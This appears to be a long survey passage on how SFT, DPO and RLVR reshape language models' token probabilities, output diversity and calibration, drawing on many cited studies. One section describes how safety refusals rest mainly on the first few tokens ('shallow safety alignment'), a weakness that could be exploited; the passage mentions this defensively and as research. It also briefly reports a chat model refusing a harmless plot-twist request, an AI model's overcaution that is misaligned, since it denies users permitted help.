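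Repeated passes through a fixed dataset probably exaggerate the decline, because DPO keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already unlikely. This happens less when developers make only one pass or regularly sample new pairs. But displacement can occur without repetition. Chen and colleagues made only one pass, and DPO still often lowered the probability of both responses in Pythia-2.8B.

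Most of the studies also reuse the same two datasets, and one of these, UltraFeedback, contains many pairs of nearly identical answers. Yang and colleagues quote a pair in which both answers to a reading question say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds only that Dan is the protagonist. The theory predicts the most displacement for pairs like this, so a dataset whose paired answers differ more could produce much less of it.

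Scoring a fixed list of texts also can't reveal that a response outside the list has gained probability. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the log-probabilities of the preferred refusals fell, but this could have meant that the models were refusing in different words. Only newly generated answers showed that the models had started to comply.

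## Comparing base and tuned models token by token

The change in a whole response's log-probability shows how much training affected the response, but not which words it affected. Researchers find those words by comparing the token probabilities of a finished tuned model and its base model at every position in a text. They need only the two sets of weights, so the method also works for models whose developers keep their training data secret. However, it measures the combined effect of all the tuning stages, so it usually can't separate the effect of SFT from that of the preference training that followed.

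### Base ranks

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model answer a question by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. They then ran the base model over the same question and answer with teacher forcing, and recorded where each answer token ranked among the base model's predictions. They call this the token's base rank. A position is unshifted if the base rank is one, because the base model would have picked the same token. It is marginal if the rank is two or three, and shifted if the rank is greater than three.

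They did this for 1,000 prompts, 200 of which were meant to test safety, and for three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters.

| Base model | Tuned model | Tuning | Rank 1 | Rank 2 or 3 | Rank 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | SFT | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | SFT | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

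For Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92.2% of the tokens were among the base model's top three, and the other 7.8% were shifted. This is the highest shifted share of the three pairs, and slightly above the 5 to 7% that Lin and colleagues report. Llama-2-7B-Chat is also the only one of the tuned models with preference training, but it and Vicuna learned from different data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to RLHF.

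The tokens that shifted often included "Hello", "Thank", "Please", "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the beginning of "Remember". The end-of-response marker topped all three lists of shifted tokens, which suggests that tuning also changes when a model stops writing. The base model still ranked most factual words first. For example, when asked for the smallest breed of dog, Llama-2-7B-Chat named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length, and most of these words were also the base model's top choices. The two models' predictions became more alike as the answer went on. The KL divergence between them fell, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose to nearly one towards the end.

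Lin and colleagues take these results as strong, direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Each tuned model received the question in its official chat format, but the base model received it in a plainer format with headings. Some of the shifts reflected in the percentages, especially those near the start of an answer, may therefore come from the format rather than from tuning.

### The same method on reasoning models

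Unlike the Llama-2 generation, which wrote fairly short chat answers, newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Li, Yang and colleagues applied the base-rank method to one of these newer models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025). They replayed its solutions to mathematics and science problems through three 1.5-billion-parameter models: a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a small reasoning model. They counted a mismatch whenever a smaller model ranked a different token first.

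The mismatch rate between an instruction-tuned model and a base model fell as the text went on, which agrees with the earlier result. Between the large reasoning model and the small base and instruction-tuned models, the rate instead fell to about 0.2, then rose and stayed near 0.3. Common mismatches included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", and they clustered at the beginnings of sentences. Within a sentence, the rate dropped from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first few tokens.

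Part of the mismatch may reflect size, since a model with 32 billion parameters will differ from one with 1.5 billion whatever its training. But size alone does not explain the later rise, because the small reasoning model had a low mismatch rate throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. However, the rise could also be stylistic. A reasoning model keeps starting sentences with phrases such as "Wait", so a stylistic difference could persist through the whole text, unlike a chat model's single greeting. The Llama-2-era finding that the two models grow steadily more alike as a response gets longer does not carry over.

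### Few shifts do not mean that only style has changed

At each position in this kind of test, the base model's input includes the tuned model's earlier words, including any shifted tokens, and this makes the next token much easier to predict. If the base model ranks "Chihuahua" first after "The smallest dog breed is the", that is good evidence that it has the fact stored, but not that it would have answered the question instead of adding more questions.

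Much of any text is also easy to predict. Once a long word has begun, its remaining tokens are often obvious, and so are many prepositions and punctuation marks. Almost any two competent models would therefore agree on some tokens, and a figure of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how often such models agree.

*Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different question but makes a related comparison, between Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a copy of the same model that had the correct answer in its prompt. On text written by the copy, the two ranked the same token first at 93.1% of positions for the easiest mathematics problems and at 90.8% for the hardest. The tokens to which the model without the answer gave low probability included both phrases imitated from the reference solution and corrections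 to the reasoning.

One problem in their paper asks for the number of vertical asymptotes of 2/(x² + x − 6). Without the solution in its prompt, the model treats x = 2 as a zero of the numerator too, although the numerator is the constant 2, and gives one asymptote instead of two. With the solution, it treats the numerator as never zero and gives the right answer. The two versions differ in prompt, not training, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of tuning. But it shows that two models can agree on more than 90% of tokens and still differ in whether they solve the problem.

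A token's rank can also stay the same while its probability changes greatly. Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.4 at each of ten positions, and tuning raises this to 0.99. All ten positions count as unshifted, yet the chance of sampling all ten tokens has risen from about 0.01% to 90%. Conversely, when several tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change can move a token from first place to fourth.

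Even a small share of shifted tokens affects almost every answer. If 6% of tokens are shifted and positions are independent, the probability that a 100-token answer contains none is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Real positions are not independent, so the probability is lower if shifts are concentrated at the start of every answer, and higher if some answers contain many shifts and others few. Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers averaged 247 words, so a shifted share of 7.8% means at least 19 shifted tokens in a typical answer.

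Since the model adds each token to its input, one shifted token can change everything that comes after it. It is therefore doubtful that "cannot", "However" and "Instead" should be classed as style. A response that begins "I cannot" is likely to be a refusal, and whether an assistant refuses is a matter of content. Lin and colleagues describe a large Llama-2 chat model that declined to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery. They also asked Mistral-7B-Instruct whether Facebook had changed its name, and it answered "No". The base model, with a few example answers in its prompt, correctly named Meta. This is a single case, but it shows that one token can determine whether an answer is true. Lin and colleagues suggest that the tuned model had overfitted its training data and forgotten what it had learned.

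### Safety training and the first few tokens

Refusals are useful for studying how token position matters because they tend to open the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave tuned models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the tuned Gemma-7B with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

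To see where tuning had changed the probabilities, they paired the same requests with harmful answers written by another model and computed the KL divergence of each tuned model from its base model at every position in those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later for both Llama-2 and Gemma. Unlike the answers in Lin and colleagues' test, these were ones the tuned models would almost never write themselves, but the largest differences came early in both tests.

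Qi and colleagues also found that base models rarely give harmful responses when made to begin with a refusal. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When each response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", these figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore produce most of its visible effect by making the first few tokens of a refusal likely.

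Qi and colleagues call this concentration of changes at the start of a response shallow safety alignment, and argue that it leaves safe behaviour less robust than it appears. They attribute it to the fact that neither training stage does much to change later tokens. People who write example answers for SFT don't begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model trains on its own responses, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, it gets almost no feedback on what to do after a different opening. When Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a harmful opening is followed by a refusal, the divergence increased at later positions too, so the concentration at the start is partly a product of the data.

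*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a newer and much smaller model. The study compared the model with a copy whose prompt encouraged safe behaviour, using the model's own responses to 500 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after position 30. It was especially high at "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly" and at some formatting marks, even after allowing for their position. Both copies had the same weights, so these differences come from the safety prompt rather than from training.

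### Why early tokens change most

Gradient size partly explains this. SFT pushes an example token's logit harder when the token is less likely. The gradient's size is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.98 for one with probability 0.02. A base model could begin a response in many ways, so the opening in a training example often has a low probability. Later tokens are easier to predict because the words before them rule out most alternatives.

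Qi and colleagues measured this during further SFT of Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers with openings that it would rarely produce. The loss and the gradient were largest at the first few positions, and after a few updates the KL divergence from the starting model was also largest there.

Each early token has a larger gradient, but there are many more late tokens. Suppose a response has 5 opening tokens with probability 0.02 each and 295 later tokens with probability 0.95 each. The logit gradient magnitudes sum to 4.9 for the opening tokens and 14.75 for the later ones. The later gradients come from many different contexts and may partly cancel out, but they can still change the model considerably.

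This helps explain another result from Fu and colleagues, who reproduced a method that runs SFT on a model's own safe responses. The trained model still diverged from the safety-prompted copy throughout the response, including the opening. They attribute this to the SFT loss, which weights every token equally and so dilutes the signal from the few tokens that decide between helping and refusing. The tokens' gradients are unequal despite the equal weights, but the signal can still be diluted because a response has only a few opening tokens and hundreds of others.

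According to the gradient explanation, any unlikely token gets a large gradient, whether it is a greeting, a correction to an argument or a wrong date. Stylistic words may dominate the lists of shifted tokens because the base model already predicted most of the content in the training examples. A dataset full of facts or methods that the base model had not learned would produce large gradients at the words expressing them instead.

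### Reinforcement learning changes fewer positions than SFT

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared whole distributions instead of ranks. Its main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, and it examined two models trained from that base with RLVR. One, called SimpleRL, was trained with a fairly conservative method, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a looser limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. The researchers had each trained model solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, then ran the base model over the same solutions.

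They measured the difference at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two models' next-token distributions, and $m$ is their average. Unlike KL divergence, this measure gives the same value when $p$ and $q$ swap places, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. In the museum example, where the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.644 to 0.831, the measure is 0.02.

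The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest at the start of a solution and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual solutions also had large changes scattered throughout. Meng and colleagues found similarly sparse changes in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and on a set of science questions.

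The researchers calculated these figures from shortened distributions, keeping only the most likely tokens at each position that together reach a probability of 0.7, because the models sampled from these. Shortening can hide a change completely. If a token rises from 0.75 to 0.99, it is the only one left in both distributions, and the divergence is zero. Shortening can also exaggerate a change. In the museum example, "No" is kept before training but dropped after it, which raises the measured divergence from 0.02 to 0.10. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions.

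Their data also show that base ranks can miss many changes in token probabilities. About 30% of positions with a divergence above 0.1 had the same top token before and after training, so Lin and colleagues would have called them unshifted. Across all positions above that threshold, the base model's top three tokens included more than 80% of the DAPO model's top tokens and more than 90% of SimpleRL's. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. RLVR mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible, although the rare exceptions may still matter.

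Lists of changed words can also mislead. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at positions with high divergence, largely because it is so common. At most of its occurrences, the divergence was low. The same problem could affect lists of shifted tokens in chat models.

For comparison, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on 42,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, going through the data five times. This changed many more positions, and the divergence stayed high throughout the response. SFT also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three and more tokens with a very low base probability.

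The sparse changes in the RLVR models are therefore not typical of all fine-tuning. But the experiment does not show that the SFT loss causes the difference, because the SFT model also learned from another model's solutions, while the RLVR models learned from their own attempts. A model mostly samples tokens to which it already gives a high probability, so their gradients are small. SFT on the model's own correct solutions might produce much sparser changes.

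The gradient explanation doesn't cover everything that RLVR does, either. It predicts few changes where the base model was already confident, which fits SimpleRL fairly well, but DAPO also changed some confident predictions. The limit on updates seems to play a part. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO under two different limits, the tighter one led to changes at fewer positions, but the largest changes were bigger.

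### Swapping tokens between models

These comparisons show only that the models differ at certain positions. To test whether those positions matter, Meng and colleagues used two models to generate a single solution. The base model generated tokens by default, but the RLVR model chose the next token whenever the divergence between the two exceeded a threshold. They also did the reverse, with the RLVR model as the default and the base model choosing tokens at the points of divergence. In both cases, they set a limit on the number of swaps, after which the default model finished the solution.

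The table shows how many swaps brought the main writer to roughly the other model's accuracy. The counts leave out swaps in which both models chose the same token. Accuracy before the swaps is the average over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Exam | RLVR model | Main writer | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
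| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RLVR | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RLVR | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RLVR | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RLVR | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

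Replacing fewer than 8% of the base model's tokens let it solve more than five times as many problems. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was responsible, but even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. The base-model tokens that ruined the RLVR solutions were mostly plausible, and a reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals.

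This is the most direct evidence that a small share of changed tokens doesn't imply a small change in ability. It also supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the base model could carry out most of each solution once it was on the right path. But the base model did not find that path by itself. The procedure had to run the RLVR model at every position to decide where to replace a token and which token to use, so even two hundred of these choices can reflect a lot of mathematical ability.

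Li and colleagues obtained a similar result when they had a strong reasoning model start sentences and a weaker model finish them. Depending on the settings, the pair kept 86 to 100% of the strong model's performance on four benchmarks. But the strong model kept writing until the two models agreed on several tokens in a row, so it contributed more than an occasional "Wait".

Meng and colleagues also tried to use their finding in training by giving extra weight to tokens whose distribution had changed a lot in recent updates. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three competitions rose from 42.5 to 45.1. But giving extra weight to tokens that had changed little raised it to 44.9. Since opposite weightings helped almost equally, the gain is weak evidence about which tokens should get more weight.

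### What follows for DPO

Meng and colleagues did not test a DPO model, so their results may not apply to DPO. If RLVR and SFT differ mainly because of who wrote the training text, the effect of DPO should depend on its preference pairs. On-policy pairs, which are sampled from the model being trained, would tend to change token probabilities at few positions, while off-policy pairs could change them at many more, as SFT on another model's solutions did.

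The changes may also occur at different positions. If the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same words, the two DPO steps cancel on those words. DPO then acts directly only from the first token where the responses differ, which could be well into the answer. For example, if both responses are refusals that open with "I cannot", DPO doesn't directly strengthen that opening, and its probability could change only through shared weights.

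Some evidence suggests that DPO can change token probabilities at many positions in a response. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the summed log-probability of the top tokens along a chosen response rose by 50. A top token that goes from a probability of 0.1 to certainty adds 2.3 to this sum, so a rise of 50 would take more than 20 such positions. One careful pass through the data might change far fewer positions than their repeated passes did. Ranks under the base model would be a poor way to check, since a token that was already at the top stays at rank one however much its probability grows.

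## Measuring diversity and confidence across the whole output

Measures of the whole distribution capture changes in probability that base ranks miss. Researchers use these measures to estimate how many different answers a model might give and to check whether its probabilities match how often it is right.

### The branching factor

The branching factor expresses entropy as an effective number of choices. For a single token, it is the exponential of the entropy. Two possible tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33 and a branching factor of about 1.4, while four equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 4. In the museum example, training lowers the branching factor from 2.6 to 1.8.

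For responses of $N$ tokens, the definition is

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\Big)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at position $t$, averaged over the texts that the model might have written up to that point. The effective number of different responses is $B^N$, so small differences compound. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 gives about 38 effective responses, and one of 2.4 gives about 40 million.

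In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) compared base and tuned models from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families on exam questions, news writing, stories and other tasks. They sampled 50 responses per prompt. At each position, they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9, and computed entropy from this truncated distribution. For long responses, they used the negative log-probability divided by the length, which approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer.

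Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the start of some answers, it fell from about 12 to 1.2. Tuning also affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

As with the divergence measurements, truncating the distribution can distort these numbers. In the museum example, the 0.9 cut-off would make the reduction look like a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.4. The gap between base and tuned models also depends on temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, so that values below one favour the most likely tokens. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the Llama-3-70B base model and 1.28 for its tuned version.

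The branching factor also doesn't measure variety of meaning. Two equally likely synonyms give a value of 2 even if the rest of the answer is the same. A token with a probability of 0.01 barely raises the value, though it may lead to a completely different answer.

The branching factor usually fell as a response went on, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. Much of the decline therefore comes from the model conditioning on its own text, while tuning mainly lowers the starting level and makes the early drop steeper. This may help explain why base and chat models agree more towards the end of an answer.

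A narrow distribution makes a model less sensitive to sampling settings. Raising the temperature to 1 and removing the cut-off reduced the accuracy of the Llama-3-70B base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of the tuned version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Tuning limited the drop less in a smaller model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, and its base model from 54.0% to 37.0%.

### Which training stage removes diversity

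The Llama developers did not release the intermediate checkpoints, so Yang, Li and Holtzman used OLMo-2 to separate the effects of SFT and DPO. They measured the branching factor on a story-writing task. SFT reduced it more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter model, but DPO reduced it more in the 13-billion-parameter model.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks at every stage. They generated 16 answers per prompt and used a separate network to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured diversity as the average distance between these lists. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, they compared only the final answers.

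| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% | |
| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% | |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Diversity of meaning | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Diversity of meaning | −38% | −23% | −5% |

The Olmo 3 figures are shares of the base model's diversity. The OLMo-2 results are evidence against either SFT or DPO being solely responsible for the loss of diversity. Even within one model family, they contradict the pattern we would then expect, in which the same stage causes most of the loss in every model and the other causes little. However, these results come from a single task with 11 story plots.

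Instruct's SFT increased diversity, though the Instruct row doesn't show this directly. The developers started it from the Think SFT model, whose diversity had fallen to 38% of the base model's, and this second round of SFT raised it to 62%. Two teacher models wrote the answers for Think, while the Instruct data came from more sources. SFT is at its optimum when the model reproduces the variety in its data, so this is roughly the result that theory predicts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that SFT has no built-in bias towards sameness, and that it can bring a model's diversity closer to the target's whether it starts too high or too low.

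The order of the stages matters too. DPO may have removed little variety from Think because SFT had left little to remove. In another pipeline that Yang, Li and Holtzman examined, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then lowered it only to 2.17. Reinforcement learning with a reward model had the same effect as DPO. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers preserved more variety.

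Some of the diversity that tuning removes comes from wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so tuning had mostly removed wrong programs. On mathematics, 57 to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. This narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most frequent, a common way to improve accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, voting among 16 answers added 24 percentage points for the base model and only 0.4 for Think, but Think already got 93% right without voting, so it had little room to improve.

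Varied wording can also make a loss of varied ideas harder to notice. On a story-writing test, Think scored higher than the base model for lexical variety (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for diversity of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54).

### Giving a base model a few tuned words

Yang, Li and Holtzman suspect that tuning mostly makes a model choose openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model would have few plausible continuations. To test this, they had the Llama-3-70B base model answer general instructions. Whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came near the start of the answer, and the branching factor dropped quickly. It fell more slowly on exam questions.

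This supports the idea that a few words can steer a base model into a narrow range of continuations it has already learned. It is weaker evidence that the first words of an answer are enough on their own, because the tuned model could supply words anywhere in the answer and always did so where the base model was least certain.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran a cleaner version of the test with a fixed opening. They asked three base models to complete metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a plain prompt, the Llama-3.1-8B base model compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the text began "Sure! Happy to help.", it called time a river in 87% of 100 samples. With the same opening, Olmo 3 called time a thief in 85%. The effect was weaker for other topics. The most common metaphor for nostalgia,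 for example, appeared in 16 to 31% of samples, depending on the model.

### Competing explanations for sameness

Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn to converge during pre-training and that tuning only reveals or strengthens this tendency. To test this, they trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 950 of the LIMA examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. The resulting model clearly favoured one metaphor for most of the five topics, although no training example mentioned those topics. The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. Adding the metaphor the model already favoured raised its share to between 48 and 92%. The model did not adopt odd comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, and still called time a river in 48% of samples.

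Their conclusion that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times in the training data, the model learned it, and real instruction datasets repeat phrases and ideas far more than theirs does. The most common metaphor also sometimes changed between the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1, so the base model does not fully determine which metaphor is most common after tuning. Some of the convergence in Olmo 3's base model may also come from the instruction data in its base training.

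Experiments with random numbers suggest a related explanation, that tuning selects one of the base model's many biases and exaggerates it. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models on 15 tasks, such as naming a random digit. They started each answer with one of 100 openings, ranging from formal to silly, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each. In the base models, the most likely numbers depended heavily on the opening. After SFT, all 100 openings led to nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one that the base model had produced for some opening. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability to the numbers that were already more likely in this distribution.

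The researchers picked the matching base distribution after seeing the SFT results, so one of the 100 candidates may be close by chance. A distribution from the OLMo 2 base model also predicted the results of SFT in Tülu 3, which builds on Llama, and this is more convincing. The pattern was less clear for numbers from 1 to 500, where later training did not concentrate probability on the expected numbers.

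In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw from a distribution stated in the prompt, such as a fair coin or equal chances for the numbers 1 to 5. They measured the total variation distance between the target and the distribution of 200 answers, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two equal. In OLMo-2, it was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Scaling up the weight change from SFT by a quarter increased the distance further. In Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.20 for the base model, 0.17 for a version with trillions of extra tokens of pre-training on code and other text, and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. More training is therefore not enough to cause the problem, which seems to come from what instruction tuning teaches.

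A different explanation starts from the people who label preference data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text because it is familiar and easy to read. They model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the typicality bias, and they leave room for noise. Putting this reward into the formula for the RLHF and DPO optimum gives

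$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which favours responses that were already likely. Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the bias, the optimum keeps these probabilities. With γ at 2, the most likely joke's probability rises to 0.66, and with γ at 4 it rises to 0.87. This increase happens at the exact optimum, so it is separate from the squeezing effect, which comes from the path training takes.

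The researchers looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of real responses that raters had judged equally correct. The response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and raters may have good reason to prefer a more typical answer if it is also clearer. The estimates also use log-probability per token and a particular rating scale, so simply dividing them by a developer's β does not give γ.

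Rater bias cannot directly explain the diversity lost during SFT, because SFT uses no preferences. It is also a weak explanation for any loss from training on preference data that no person has rated, such as the Olmo 3 pairs.

### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true, and they share many predictions. For example, they all allow a tuned model to give more varied answers when the prompt changes. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for five responses with their probabilities instead of one, which raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This shows that tuned models can still produce many of the missing answers, but it doesn't explain why they stopped producing them. Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, the diversity score was 30.0 for single requests, 58.8 for a plain list and 62.5 for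 a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method performed about the same as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in a list.

A better test of the pre-training explanation would be to take two base models with different favourite answers, such as "river" and "thief", and train both on the same instruction data. The sameness would come mainly from the base model if each kept its own favourite, and mainly from the instruction data if both moved to the most common answer in that data. Researchers could also predict the favourites from the base models before training, so that they couldn't choose a match after seeing the results.

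Testing whether rater bias reduces diversity requires controlling the preference pairs. One could run DPO from the same starting model on three datasets of equal quality, in which the chosen response is more typical, equally typical or less typical than the rejected one. If diversity fell equally in all three, rater bias could not be the cause, and the training method itself would be a more likely explanation. If diversity fell only when the chosen responses were more typical, the result would strongly support Zhang, Yu and colleagues.

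For now, the evidence for amplification is the strongest because it comes from several model families and from successive stages of training. It does not show how much the tuning data determines which of the base model's biases are amplified.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be right. Confidence can mean the probability of an answer token, the share of sampled answers that agree, or a percentage that the model writes in its response. These three measures can differ for the same question.

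Pre-training encourages calibration because miscalibration increases the loss. Suppose a model assigns 70% to its preferred answer on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. With two possible answers, its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pre-training will make this kind of correction if the model can easily predict the answer it is about to give.

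Preference training gives a model an incentive to become overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to another. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the likelier answer by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}$, or about 55, which raises its probability to 99%. The accuracy of sampled answers improves from 58% to 70% because the model now almost always gives the likelier answer, but the model is badly calibrated because it gives 99% to an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct.

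In the classic example, OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes this as the general pattern, even where tuning improves accuracy. It also attributes the problem to benchmarks that give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, since a developer who optimises for such scores will reward guessing.

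SFT can cause overconfidence as well. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) tests open models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU before and after instruction tuning, and finds the tuned ones overconfident whatever dataset they were tuned on. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the example token to the others, reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. This fits the theory of SFT, whose usual target puts all the probability on one token even when the model lacks the information to predict the answer.

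Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence in longer answers, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split its probability. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sampled many responses to each question, used another model to group them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in any answer style.

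Untuned base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step. The researchers attribute this to a model being unable to predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. Poor calibration in a reasoning model may therefore come partly from the reasoning, not only the training.

The chat format complicates the comparison further. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work tested tuned models only in this format, where a response often opens with "Sure" or "Certainly" and the first token's probability reveals little about the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. A measured loss of calibration can therefore depend on who seems to have given the answer as well as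 on what the model knows.

A tuned model's written estimates of probabilities can be more accurate than the probabilities with which it gives each answer. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys while playing 100 different people. They repeated 100 of these combinations of person and question 50 times each, and 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. The total variation distance between the role-played answers and the real survey results was 0.46. When the researchers asked the model to estimate how the public had answered, the distance fell to 0.22, which means that more than a fifth of the estimated probability would still have to move to different answers to match the survey.

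## Recovering tuned behaviour from a base model with prompts or small updates

Researchers can study tuning by measuring how far it moves a model's probabilities, or by looking for the smallest change that makes the base model behave like the tuned one. If a page of text in the prompt is enough, the base model must already have had most of what the behaviour requires, so tuning needed to add little information. The same reasoning applies if a tiny update to the weights is enough.

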